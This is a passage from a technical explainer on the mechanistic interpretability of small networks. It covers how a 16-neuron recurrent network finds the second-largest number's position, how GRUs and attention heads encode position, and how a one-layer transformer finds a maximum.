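When 1.2 arrives, neuron 4 receives 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7. One step later, neuron 2 adds that 0.7 to the 0.5 it already had.

In the formula $\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, the addition comes after the ReLU, so the trained network leaves it for the next step. Until then, it keeps $b$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ in separate neurons. Any neuron that needs the up-to-date maximum can receive both values with weight +1.

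The formulas also predict how often neuron 4 should be on. The $k$-th number of a random sequence is the largest so far with probability $1/k$, and the largest of $k$ Gaussian numbers is positive with probability $1-2^{-k}$. These two events are independent, so the expected number of steps at which neuron 4 is on is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{1-2^{-k}}{k}\approx 2.2$$

One could check this against the trained network by counting over sampled sequences. A large discrepancy would mean the rounded weights leave out something important.

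### Neurons 7 and 6

Neuron 7 receives the sum of neurons 2 and 4, minus the new number:

$$z_7'=\mathrm{ReLU}(M_t-x_t)=M_{t+1}-x_t$$

This is how far the newest number falls short of the running maximum, or zero if the newest number is a new maximum. Neurons 4 and 7 make the same comparison in opposite directions. They do the same job as the plus and minus neurons of the two-number network, with the running maximum in place of the first number.

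As a result, the network can also recover the number it has just read. After the step, neurons 2 and 4 add up to $M_{t+1}$ and neuron 7 holds $M_{t+1}-x_t$, so

$$z_2'+z_4'-z_7'=x_t$$

This works for negative numbers too.

Neuron 6 differs from neuron 7 only in its missing connection from neuron 4. It therefore receives a maximum that is one step out of date:

$$z_6'=\mathrm{ReLU}(M_{t-1}-x_t)$$

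When $x_t$ arrives, neuron 2 does not yet reflect $x_{t-1}$, so neuron 6 compares $x_t$ with the largest number up to $x_{t-2}$. By the same identity as before, its value is $\max(0,x_0,\ldots,x_{t-2},x_t)-x_t$. The first term is a leave-one-out maximum, which is the largest number when one position is ignored, in this case that of $x_{t-1}$.

In the example, when −0.3 arrives, the previous number is 1.2, which is also the maximum so far. Neuron 7 becomes the maximum minus the new number, 1.2 − (−0.3) = 1.5. Neuron 6 leaves out the previous number, so its maximum is 0.5 and it becomes 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The difference between the two neurons, 0.7, is how much the maximum would drop without the 1.2. When 0.9 arrives one step later, the previous number is −0.3. Leaving it out doesn't change the maximum, so both neurons become 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

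In general, neuron 7 minus neuron 6 is positive only if the largest number so far is positive and came just before the newest one. When positive, the difference equals the gap between the largest number and the next largest, or between the largest and zero if all the others are negative. So whether the difference is zero gives some information about the largest number's position, in a form that obeys the scaling rule.

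### Neuron 1

A similar neuron for the position two before the newest number is harder to build, because neuron 2 is only one step behind. Neuron 1 gets the value it needs from neuron 6. Just before $x_t$ arrives, neuron 6 holds $L-x_{t-1}$, where $L$ is the leave-one-out maximum that ignores $x_{t-2}$. To compare $L$ with the new number, the network has to add $x_{t-1}$ back. It can do so because $x_{t-1}$ is equal to $z_2+z_4-z_7$:

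$$z_2+z_4+z_6-z_7=x_{t-1}+(L-x_{t-1})=L$$

These are exactly the four weights in the last row of the table. The new number enters with weight −1, so neuron 1 becomes

$$z_1'=\mathrm{ReLU}(L-x_t)=\max(L,x_t)-x_t$$

The position that $L$ excludes is now two places before the newest number, so neuron 1 holds the next leave-one-out maximum, again minus the newest number.

The three neurons take these values on the example:

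| Number read | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

At the last step, the four terms of neuron 1 come from the row for −0.3 in the two tables and add up to 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.5, the maximum of the first three numbers excluding 1.2. Since 0.9 is larger, neuron 1 becomes zero.

In the row for −0.3, neuron 6 is lower than neuron 7, and in the row for 0.9, neuron 1 is lower instead. The drop moves from one neuron to the next as more numbers arrive after the largest one, so which neuron is lower than neuron 7 indicates how long ago the largest number came. At the end of the sequence, the maxima behind neurons 2, 6 and 1 ignore positions 9, 8 and 7 respectively.

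ARC deduced all these formulas from the weights and doesn't report in its post how closely they match the neurons' measured values. A reader who commented on the post provided some support by fitting neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with more general formulas that use the running maximum, the second-largest number so far and the time since the maximum arrived. That fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, but only about 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

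### A handcrafted model with all ten leave-one-out maxima

The step from neuron 6 to neuron 1 can be repeated. A new neuron wired like neuron 1, but receiving neuron 1's value instead of neuron 6's, would hold the maximum that ignores the number three before the newest. The next new neuron would ignore the number four before the newest, and so on. Seven of these new neurons would complete the set, so 12 neurons, including the five above, are enough for all ten leave-one-out maxima.

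ARC generalised the idea into a handcrafted model that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. It has 22 hidden neurons, six more than the trained network, and so 726 parameters by the formula $d+d^2+nd$. Its accuracy shows that leave-one-out maxima are useful for finding the second argmax, but because the model is larger, it doesn't show that a network with 16 neurons could do as well. The trained network may have too few neurons, which was not the problem with two numbers.

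The ten leave-one-out maxima alone cannot give the second argmax. The maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then drops to the second-largest value. In terms of the one-pass program, these maxima give the leader's value and position and the runner-up's value, but not the runner-up's position, which the network has to output.

Two sequences that begin as follows show the problem:

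| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Second argmax so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Second sequence | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 2 |

In both sequences, the leave-one-out maximum is 0.9 if we ignore position 1 and 1.2 if we ignore any other position. The newest number is also the same, so all 12 neurons in the construction above would have the same values after the first four numbers. Their only outside input is new numbers, so their values would still match if both sequences continued with the same six numbers. If those six were all below 0.9, the correct answers would still be 0 and 2, but no readout from these 12 neurons could tell the sequences apart. A working model needs at least one more neuron whose value depends on where the runner-up came.

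Nine of the ten leave-one-out maxima equal the maximum and the tenth equals the second-largest number, so their sum minus nine times the maximum is the second-largest number. A recurrent step can subtract this weighted sum of neurons from a new number before applying ReLU. Another neuron could therefore detect immediately when a new number exceeds the second-largest so far, and the network would only have to retain how long ago that happened.

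It is unclear whether the handcrafted model does this. In its post, ARC says that the model "leverages" the leave-one-out maxima but doesn't explain how it gets from them to the second position. If the model builds the maxima in the compact way described above, it has ten of its 22 neurons left for this step, but ARC doesn't say how the neurons are divided. The model is part of AlgZoo, so examining its weights should settle the question. Zihao Chen's notes, *RNNs for the 2nd argmax*, cover the trained network.

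### The floor at zero

Every maximum in these formulas includes a zero. If all the numbers so far are negative, neurons 2 and 4 are both at zero and the running maximum is 0, not the largest of the negative numbers.

In a recurrent network without biases, no single formula can recover the exact running maximum from the hidden state at every step, whatever the network's weights. Such a formula would have to give −0.5 after the network reads only −0.5, and 0 after it reads 0 and then −0.5. But an initial 0 leaves the hidden state at zero, so the network ends up in the same state in both cases and the formula must give the same result.

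The argument only rules out having the exact maximum available at every step. A network can still give a correct answer after a fixed number of steps. For example, the handcrafted network for two numbers correctly orders two negative numbers.

The floor matters at the end of the sequence only if the second-largest number is negative. If two or more numbers are positive, all ten leave-one-out maxima are the same as they would be without the floor. If exactly one number is positive, the leave-one-out maximum that ignores it is 0, so the ten maxima still show the position of the largest number but don't depend on the values of the other nine. If no numbers are positive, all ten maxima are 0 and even the position of the largest is lost.

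Each Gaussian number is positive with probability one half. Of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ equally likely patterns of signs, one has no positive number and ten have exactly one. The probability that at most one number is positive is therefore

$$\frac{1+10}{1{,}024}=\frac{11}{1{,}024}\approx1.1\%$$

The trained network's error rate is 4.7%, so even if it got every one of these sequences wrong, the floor would explain less than a quarter of its errors. It may well get some of them right, since its other neurons could carry information about negative numbers.

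For the handcrafted model, the figures are temptingly close. Suppose a model was right whenever at least two numbers were positive, and otherwise guessed at random among the positions it couldn't rule out. With one positive number it would be right one time in nine, and with none, one time in ten. Its error rate would be

$$\frac{10}{1{,}024}\cdot\frac{8}{9}+\frac{1}{1{,}024}\cdot\frac{9}{10}\approx0.96\%$$

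That matches an accuracy of 99%. But ARC gives the accuracy only to the nearest percent and doesn't describe the sequences the model gets wrong, so the errors could equally come from near-ties or from the step that finds the second-largest number's position. Testing the model only on sequences with two or more positive numbers would show whether the floor causes the errors.

### What the analysis leaves out

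ARC names three gaps in its explanation of the trained network. The first is that 11 neurons remain unexplained, and most of them have many strong connections. The five neurons above can be explained in order because neurons 2 and 4 depend only on each other, neurons 6 and 7 only on those two, and neuron 1 only on those four. A group in which each neuron's value depends on most of the others may have no place to start, and someone would then have to guess formulas for all of them together before an induction could confirm any of them.

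The explanation covers only 85 of the 432 parameters, namely the 5 input weights and 80 recurrent weights leading into the five neurons, and 69 of those recurrent weights are close to zero. The table of weights doesn't cover the readout, so it doesn't show how the running maximum or the leave-one-out maxima affect the ten logits. The other 11 neurons appear to matter too, since a reader of ARC's post found that almost every ablation lowered the accuracy dramatically.

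The second gap is that ARC has not identified counterparts in the handcrafted model for most of the trained neurons. A one-to-one match is impossible because the trained network has 16 neurons and the handcrafted model has 22. The formulas account for only three of the ten leave-one-out maxima, those that ignore positions 7, 8 and 9. The trained network might spread each of the other seven over several neurons, or it might locate earlier numbers in some other way. So, as with sequences of three numbers, the handcrafted model's accuracy is only weak evidence about how the trained network works.

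ARC treats weights that are approximately 0, +1 or −1 as exact and doesn't track the resulting errors, which can matter a good deal after ten steps. Suppose neuron 2's weight to itself were 0.98 instead of 1, with every other weight exact, and the sequence were 1.0, then eight negative numbers, then 0.9. Neuron 2 would reach 1.0 at the second step and then lose 2% at every step, so it would be down to $0.98^7\approx0.87$ when the 0.9 arrived. Neuron 4 would then switch on as if 0.9 were a new maximum.

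The errors also grow along the chain, as ARC notes, because neuron 1 depends on large values cancelling. In the example, it computed 0.5 from 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 − 1.5. If neuron 7 were 2% too high, at 1.53, the result would be 0.47, which is 6% too low. A neuron that continued the chain would inherit this error and add its own.

With two numbers, the small mismatch between coefficients was enough to predict the error rate. For this network, nobody has worked out how the deviations in the weights combine over ten steps, or which sequences they cause the network to get wrong. The formulas for five neurons therefore don't give the 95.3% figure, and ARC has made estimating it from the weights an open challenge.

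## How a recurrent network records where a number occurred

Since the 432-parameter network can't count its steps, it has to determine a number's position from how long ago the number arrived. Each number changes the hidden state when it arrives, and each later step transforms that change. If $k$ later steps have transformed the change, the number arrived at position $9-k$.

The simplest example is a single positive number $x$ at position $t$, with zeros everywhere else. The hidden state stays at zero until $x$ arrives. By the scaling rule, the final state is then $x\,v_k$, where $k=9-t$ and $v_k$ is the state that a 1 leaves behind after $k$ further steps. Engineers call a system's reaction to one isolated input its impulse response. For this network it consists of the ten vectors $v_0$ to $v_9$. (A negative number has ten vectors of its own, because it switches on different neurons.)

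The network can record position only in the proportions between neurons, so the vectors for different positions must point in different directions. If a trace halved in length every five steps but kept its direction, a final state of length 0.5 could come from a 0.5 at the last position or from a 1.0 five positions earlier.

### Rotation as a clock

A rotation produces ten different directions from only two neurons. Ignore ReLU for the moment, and let the recurrent matrix turn the hidden state by 36° at every step:

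$$W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos36^\circ&-\sin36^\circ\\\sin36^\circ&\cos36^\circ\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.81&-0.59\\0.59&0.81\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

If a 2 arrives at position 7 and zeros follow, the state moves around a circle:

| After position | Hidden state | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | (2.00, 0.00) | 0° |
| 8 | (1.62, 1.18) | 36° |
| 9 | (0.62, 1.90) | 72° |

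The final angle is 36° times the number of steps since the 2 arrived. To recover the position from this angle, we give the logit of position $i$ the readout weights $(\cos 36^\circ k,\ \sin 36^\circ k)$ with $k=9-i$. Each logit is then $x$ times the cosine of the angle between the state and that position's direction. Position 7 gets 2.00, its neighbours 6 and 8 get 1.62, and position 2, on the opposite side of the circle, gets −2.00. Doubling $x$ doubles all ten logits, so the predicted position stays the same.

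Four ReLU neurons can carry out this rotation if each coordinate gets a plus–minus pair like the one in the two-number network. Two neurons aren't enough, because the coordinates are sometimes negative and ReLU can't output negative numbers. At each step, the recurrent matrix subtracts within each pair to recover the coordinates and rotates them, and ReLU then splits them into positive and negative parts again.

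A more obvious design is a chain of neurons, one per position, in which each neuron passes its value to the next at every step. The rotation needs only four ReLU neurons however long the sequence is, but its margins are smaller. With ten positions, the highest wrong logit is 19% below the right one, and with a hundred it would be only 0.2% below.

The ratio between two neurons that fade at different rates would also record elapsed time. If one kept 90% of its value at each step and the other kept 50%, the ratio of the second to the first would fall from 1 to 0.56 after one step and to about 0.005 after nine. But the oldest positions would be hard to tell apart because their directions would differ by only a fraction of a degree, whereas a rotation spaces all ten positions equally.

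If the matrix also shrinks or stretches the state while rotating it, the state traces a spiral instead of a circle. The angle still gives the elapsed time, but older numbers count for less than recent ones if the state shrinks, and for more if it stretches.

### Two traces in the same state

When the sequence contains several nonzero numbers, a rotation without ReLU adds up their traces. Suppose the sequence has 1.3 at position 7, 1.7 at position 9 and zeros elsewhere. The final state is the sum of a vector of length 1.3 at 72° and one of length 1.7 at 0°. This sum points at about 30°, which is closest to the direction for position 8, so the network would output position 8, which holds neither number.

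A clock alone can't solve the task, because the network also has to suppress the trace of the largest number while keeping the trace of the second-largest readable, whichever arrives first. Only the ReLUs can distinguish the two, because without them each logit would be a fixed weighted sum of the ten inputs.

By 9 February 2026, two readers had commented on ARC's post with informal analyses of how the trained network does this. The analyses have not been peer reviewed, and both readers say their understanding is incomplete.

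### A formula for four neurons

One reader looked at neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and fitted the part of their input that comes from the previous hidden state, before the network adds the new number and applies ReLU. For neuron $j$, the formula is

$$\big(W^{hh}h_t\big)_j\approx a_j(\delta)\,M_t+b_j(\delta)\,\max(S_t,0)$$

Here $M_t$ is the running maximum, $S_t$ is the second-largest number so far, and $\delta$ is how long ago the maximum arrived. The coefficients $a_j$ and $b_j$ change with $\delta$, so the same $M_t$ and $S_t$ produce different inputs to the neurons at different values of $\delta$.

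For three of these neurons, ARC's reading of the weights predicts what the coefficients should be. Neuron 7 receives the running maximum, while neurons 6 and 1 receive leave-one-out maxima, which drop to the second-largest value when the position they ignore holds the maximum. In terms of the number now arriving, the predictions are:

| Recurrent input to | Maximum came one step earlier | Two steps earlier | Three or more steps earlier |
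|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 7 | $M_t$ | $M_t$ | $M_t$ |
| Neuron 6 | $\max(S_t,0)$ | $M_t$ | $M_t$ |
| Neuron 1 | $M_t$ | $\max(S_t,0)$ | $M_t$ |

Every coefficient in the table is 0 or 1. The reader's formula allows any value and also covers neuron 8, which ARC did not explain. Comparing the fitted coefficients with the table would be an easy test of ARC's approximations.

The fit's $R^2$ of 0.992 still leaves a typical error of about 9% of the typical variation in the neurons' inputs. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measured values that a formula accounts for, and the square root of the remaining share gives the typical error as a fraction of the typical variation. On the subsets where $R^2$ is nearer 0.95, the error is about 22%. Errors of that size could easily change the answer when the two largest numbers are close together.

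The formula also doesn't compress the weights much. It can have up to 72 fitted numbers, two for each of the four neurons at each of the nine possible ages of the maximum, while only 68 weights lead into those neurons. It is useful because it relates the neurons to quantities that a person can recognise.

For any fixed $\delta$, the four inputs are a combination of two fixed vectors, one multiplied by $M_t$ and the other by $\max(S_t,0)$, so they lie in a plane that changes with $\delta$. The proportions between neurons can therefore record where the maximum occurred. But the formula, like the leave-one-out maxima, doesn't depend on where the second-largest number occurred. The reader acknowledged this gap and said they had only a partial account of how the weights produce the fitted behaviour.

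### Sequences with only two numbers

The other reader, Martin Keane, made the problem easier by setting every input except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose from 95.3% to 100%. He also tried keeping only the largest number, which isolates the impulse response.

The 100% accuracy suggests that the network has a sound method for two numbers and that its errors come mostly from interference by the other eight. The figure is probably rounded, because the trained weights would have to cancel exactly for the network to get every near-tie right. The test also makes little sense for the rare sequences whose second-largest number is negative, because the zeros would then be larger than that number.

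Keane sorted most of the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons" according to their behaviour and their recurrent weights, with neurons 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. He found that the comparators behave differently in the two orders of arrival:

- If the largest number comes first, the set of comparators that ReLU switches off is different for each gap between the two numbers.
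- If the second-largest comes first, the largest switches off all the comparators when it arrives.

ARC's formulas for neurons 1, 6 and 7 predict part of this pattern. Suppose the largest number, $M$, comes first and the second-largest, $S$, arrives later. Neuron 7 then holds $M-S$. So do neurons 6 and 1, unless the position they ignore is the one that holds $M$, in which case they are at zero:

| Steps from $M$ to $S$ | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
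|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | on |
| 2 | on | on | off |
| 3 or more | on | on | on |

These three neurons distinguish gaps of one and two steps from each other and from all longer gaps. The network would need more comparators to distinguish all nine possible gaps. In the other order, the newest number is a new maximum, so all three formulas give zero, as Keane observed.

This explains why the network must handle the two orders differently. When the largest number comes first, the comparators can register the gap when the second-largest arrives. When the largest comes last, it erases what the comparators held about the earlier number, so the network must store that number's position elsewhere. The wave neurons are likely candidates, since Keane describes some of the network's subcircuits as oscillatory.

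### A spiral and an offset

Keane then tracked the whole hidden state and found that it follows a spiral over time. The readout converts the angle along the spiral into logits for the ten positions. He calls this a "phase wheel". It works like the rotation above, although nobody designed this network to contain a rotation.

The main spiral has the same shape whichever of the two numbers comes first, so it can't by itself settle which position to output. For that, Keane compared sequences with the same two positions but the opposite order, for example one with the largest number at position 2 and the second-largest at 6, and one with the two swapped. Their final states differ by a smaller vector, about a quarter the size of the main spiral, which he calls the discrimination offset. If $m$ is the position of the largest number and $s$ that of the second-largest in the sequence where the largest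 comes first, then

$$h_{\text{largest first}}-h_{\text{second-largest first}}\approx f(m)-f(s)$$

Each position thus has one vector $f$, which the network adds if the position holds the largest number and subtracts if it holds the second-largest. Ten vectors are enough to describe the offset for all 45 pairs of positions. In the example, when the largest number is at position 2, the offset lowers the logit of position 2 and raises the logit of position 6. Swapping the two numbers reverses both changes.

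A plain rotation also produces an offset of this form, but with the wrong sign. Let $u_i$ be the direction in the final state along which a number at position $i$ contributes. Placing the largest number $M$ at position $m$ and the second-largest $S$ at $s$, rather than the reverse, changes the sum of their contributions by $(M-S)(u_m-u_s)$. This raises the logit of position $m$ relative to that of $s$, which favours the largest number. The trained network has to favour the second-largest, so its nonlinear steps must more than cancel this effect.

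Keane's measurements are evidence against the simplest way to do that, which would be to add a shrunken copy of the main spiral with its sign reversed. He used principal components, the directions in which a set of points varies most, second most and so on. The offset vectors lie almost in a plane and trace an approximate spiral. Their first component nearly matches the second component of the main spiral, with a cosine of 0.92 (an angle of 23°), and their second matches the main spiral's first less closely, with a cosine of 0.67 (48°). Two random directions in a space of 16 neurons would typically have a cosine of only about 0.2, so the overlap is well above chance. But the correlation between the two spirals, position by position, is 0.04, whereas a reversed copy would have a correlation of −1.

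According to Keane, the network therefore uses roughly the same few dimensions both to hold a pair of positions and to mark which of them has the larger number. He also reports that neurons rarely switch on or off as he varies the sizes and positions of the two numbers, so most of the readout is linear.

### From observed patterns to the weights

Jacob Hilton, who wrote one of the sets of notes on the 32-parameter network, asked in the comments on ARC's post whether Keane could turn this argument into an estimate of the network's accuracy. He thought Keane was getting close but would have to "deduce correlations from the weights, rather than just observe them empirically".

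The two-number network's error rate followed from its weights, but Keane computed his cosines and correlations from hidden states he recorded while running the 432-parameter network. These measurements describe the network well on those inputs, but they don't explain why its weights produce the spiral's rate of turning or the offset's sign.

Keane's next analysis went some way towards an answer. He worked out the activation patterns, which reduce the remaining steps to matrix multiplications, and combined them:

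$$h_{\text{final}}=\Phi\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a\,w_g+b\,W^{hi}\big)$$

Here $a$ is the number that arrives first and $b$ is the number that arrives $g$ steps later. The vector $w_g$ is what an input of 1 contributes to the neurons' inputs $g$ steps later. The matrix $\Phi$ applies all the steps after $b$, and it is different for each combination of positions and order.

Keane measured the spectral radius of each $\Phi$, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Applying the same matrix repeatedly would, in the long run, multiply the size of the state by about this factor each time. A pure rotation has a spectral radius of 1. He also measured the spectral gap, which is how much larger the largest eigenvalue is than the next.

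| | Largest number first | Second-largest number first |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius of $\Phi$ | 0.76 to 1.05 | 1.37 to 2.91 |
| Spectral gap | small | larger |
| Share of logit variance | 94–98% from the top three singular values | 87–93% from the top one |

When the largest number comes first, $\Phi$ roughly preserves the size of the state and several directions persist, but when that number comes last, $\Phi$ amplifies the state and one direction dominates. Keane concludes that the network works quite differently in the two cases.

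The radii are less informative than they look because each $\Phi$ combines several steps and the network applies it only once. Growth of about 14% per step would reach 2.91 after eight steps, so the radii are comparable only between matrices that cover the same number of steps. For a single application, the singular values are a better measure because they give the actual stretching along a set of perpendicular directions.

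The last row of the table uses the singular values of $W^{oh}\Phi$, the matrix whose output is the logits. Almost all the variation in the ten logits lies in two or three dimensions. Two are enough for ten different answers, as the rotation above showed. If $\Phi$ were always the same, one dimension would not be enough, because all ten logits would be fixed multiples of one quantity and only two positions could ever have the highest logit. The network can still give ten answers when one direction dominates, because the position with the highest logit along that direction can change with $\Phi$.

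It seems feasible to finish this analysis exactly for sequences with two positive numbers and eight zeros. There are 90 ways to place the largest and second-largest numbers. For each placement, the scaling rule means the answer depends only on the ratio $S/M$, which lies between 0 and 1. A computer could therefore use the weights alone to follow each placement across the full range of ratios, find every ratio at which a neuron switches, and list all the errors.

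Even so, it would not give the figure ARC wants. The network makes almost no mistakes on such sequences, so a perfect analysis of them would predict an accuracy near 100%, not 95.3%. The errors this leaves out depend on the other eight numbers, which aren't small. Among ten Gaussian numbers, the largest is about 1.54 on average, the second-largest 1.00, the third-largest 0.66 and the smallest −1.54. Each of the other eight leaves a trace in the network's state and can switch neurons on or off, so someone would have to work out from the weights how often these disturbances change the answer.

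### Position as size in gated networks

In other recurrent networks, the size of a trace can record position. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. In a GRU, a learned gate controls how much of each neuron's value the network overwrites at each step. While repeating the sequence, the network receives each symbol it produces as its next input.

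The smallest of these networks store every symbol in the same way but at a different scale. Suppose the symbols A and B correspond to perpendicular directions and the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence B, A, B then becomes

$$1\cdot B+0.1\cdot A+0.01\cdot B=1.01\,B+0.1\,A$$

The strongest direction is B, so the network produces B. It then receives B as input and subtracts it at full scale, which leaves $0.1\,A+0.01\,B$. A is now the strongest, and subtracting it leaves the final B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

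They tested the idea by editing the hidden state after the network had read a sequence. To change the symbol at position $j$, they added the difference between the vectors for the new and old symbols, multiplied by a scale that depended on $j$. They learned the vectors and the scale from data, and counted how often the network then repeated the edited sequence. They also tried two other edits, one based on a separate set of directions for each position and the other on a separate set for each pair of neighbouring symbols.

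| Neurons | Accuracy on the task | Edit by position | Edit by neighbouring pair | Edit by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the edit by scale works on the two smallest networks. It relies mainly on a scale that changes exponentially with position. When Csordás and colleagues removed this exponential change, accuracy fell to 21%. The behavior of the gates is consistent with this result. In the network with 64 neurons, the gates close gradually and all together over the sequence, so later symbols enter at smaller scales. In the network with 1,024 neurons, different gates close sharply at different times, which reserves separate neurons for each position.

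The edit by scale also works on the large networks, even though they have separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that its flexible scales can imitate the large networks' gates closely enough. So a successful edit alone doesn't prove that a network stores position by size. The evidence is stronger for the small networks because the other edits fail on them. Simple decoders that try to read the whole sequence at once also fail, while decoders that remove one symbol at a time succeed.

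The network probably uses the onion code because it has too few dimensions to give each symbol a separate direction at every position. For 30 symbols and nine positions, that would take 270 directions in a 64-dimensional space, whereas the onion code needs only 30 directions at nine scales. But the network can read a symbol only after removing those stored at larger scales, which suits repeating a list but not looking up an arbitrary entry.

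The 432-parameter network can't use this code unchanged. In the repetition task, each symbol's vector has a fixed size, so the network can use scale to record position. In the second-argmax task, the size of a trace already depends on the number itself, and the network has to answer immediately, without removing stored items one at a time. If Keane's analysis is right, the network's 16 neurons use angle where the small GRUs use scale, but they too pack several positions into a few shared dimensions. Larger second-argmax networks might then use separate neurons for each position, as the larger GRUs did. One could test this by training networks with 32 or 64 neurons on the same ten-number sequences and checking whether the spiral disappears.

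## Finding the maximum with attention

A recurrent network has to store everything it will need later in one hidden state. A transformer instead keeps a separate vector for each item in the sequence, and its attention heads move information between these vectors. It can therefore score all the numbers at once, without keeping a running maximum.

Each vector $x_i$ starts as the sum of a token embedding, which depends on the item, and a position embedding, which depends on its place in the sequence. An attention head multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to produce a query $q$ for the last item, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every item. Its output at the last position is a weighted average of the values:

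$$s_i=\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the queries and keys, and softmax turns the scores $s_i$ into the weights $\alpha_i$. An item whose score is 1 higher than another's gets $e\approx2.72$ times as much weight. The matrices that produce the scores form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The matrices that turn an attended item into a change in the logits form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies. The two circuits can be analysed separately.

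### A transformer for the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformer has one layer with one attention head, no feedforward layers and no biases, and its vectors have 32 entries. Across 151 training runs with different random seeds, the average accuracy was 99.92%. The network has 64 logits, one for each possible number, so it outputs the largest number itself rather than its position in the sequence (the argmax).

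Unlike the AlgZoo networks, which receive numbers as quantities, this network receives them as tokens. The numbers 49 and 50 are two of 64 symbols, and nothing in the input indicates which is larger, so the network has to learn the order from examples.

Multiplying the embeddings through the QK circuit gives a 64 × 64 table with a score for every combination of last number and attended number. Gross and colleagues simplified this table with singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of patterns, each a column profile times a row profile. A pattern's singular value measures its strength. The largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is only about 13, so a single pattern accounts for almost the whole table. In that pattern, the profile over last numbers is nearly constant and the profile over attended numbers rises with size. The head therefore scores each number by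 its size, almost regardless of the last number.

On average, the score rises by 1.236 when the attended number rises by 1. Each number therefore gets $e^{1.236}\approx3.44$ times as much attention as the number just below it. We can roughly recover this step from the singular value. The constant profile equals about 1/8 everywhere, because 64 equal entries of 1/8 have a combined length of 1. If the other profile rose in 64 equal steps around zero, each step would be 1/147.8, and the score would rise by

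$$\frac{7{,}800}{8\,\sqrt{32}\times147.8}\approx1.17$$

The remaining patterns are weak on average, but they could matter in the worst case. A pattern with singular value 13 spread evenly over the table would change each score by only about 0.04. If it were concentrated in one entry, it could change that score by 2.3, which is more than the step between neighbouring numbers. A proof of a lower bound on accuracy has to rule out such concentration, although the possibility makes little difference to a description of typical behaviour.

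The OV circuit gives a second 64 × 64 table, which lists how attending to each number affects each logit. On average, a number's effect on its own logit is 21.7 higher than its effect on another number's logit, so the head copies what it attends to. For numbers up to about 6, the copying is unreliable because the largest effect may be on a different logit. This matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 1 list in 7,000. The average error rate is about 1 in 1,250, so most errors must have another cause.

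The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the position-dependent part of the scores, accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. This network therefore doesn't need the argmax and doesn't compute it. Another network could use the same scores to find the argmax by copying the attended item's position embedding instead of its token embedding. Attention would then avoid much of the difficulty recurrent networks have with position, because every item's position remains available until the end.

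### Attention as a weighted vote

The head never attends only to the maximum. In the list 50, 49, 10, 3, the number 50 gets 3.44 times as much attention as 49, and the other two get practically none, so 50's share is $3.44/(3.44+1)$, or about 77%. The two numbers contribute to separate logits, so the network doesn't average them to 49.77. In effect, it outputs the number with the largest total share of attention, which here is 50.

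If 49 occurs more than once, its copies add up:

| List | Attention to 50 | Attention to all 49s | Logit of 50 minus logit of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 10, 3 | 77% | 23% | 11.9 |
| 50, 49, 49, 49 | 53% | 47% | 1.5 |
| 50, 49, 49, 49, 49 | 46% | 54% | −1.6 |

With three copies of 49, the maximum still gets the higher logit, but with four copies, 49 does. This simplified calculation uses the average step for every pair of neighbours and the average effect of the OV circuit. It leaves out the direct path, by which the last number affects the logits without passing through the head. The last row is also hypothetical, since the network has position embeddings for only four numbers.

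Even the second row is uncertain. Entries in the direct path are typically about 2.5 in size, more than the lead of 1.5, so some of the 151 networks may get lists wrong when they consist of one number and three copies of the number just below it. Training would do little to correct this, because only 252 of the 16.8 million possible lists have this form.

The maximum gets more attention than $m$ copies of the second-largest number combined if $e^{s_1}>m\,e^{s_2}$, or $s_1-s_2>\log m$. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition for finding a minimum. Since $\log 3\approx1.10$ and $\log4\approx1.39$, the learned step of 1.236 is enough for lists of four but not for lists of five.

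### Why attention spreads out in longer lists

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that no softmax head of the usual kind can stay focused on a single item as lists grow. Suppose the highest and lowest scores in a list of $n$ items differ by at most $\delta$. The sum below the fraction line in $\alpha_i$ then has $n$ terms, each at least $e^{s_i-\delta}$, so

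$$\alpha_i\le\frac{e^{s_i}}{n\,e^{s_i-\delta}}=\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

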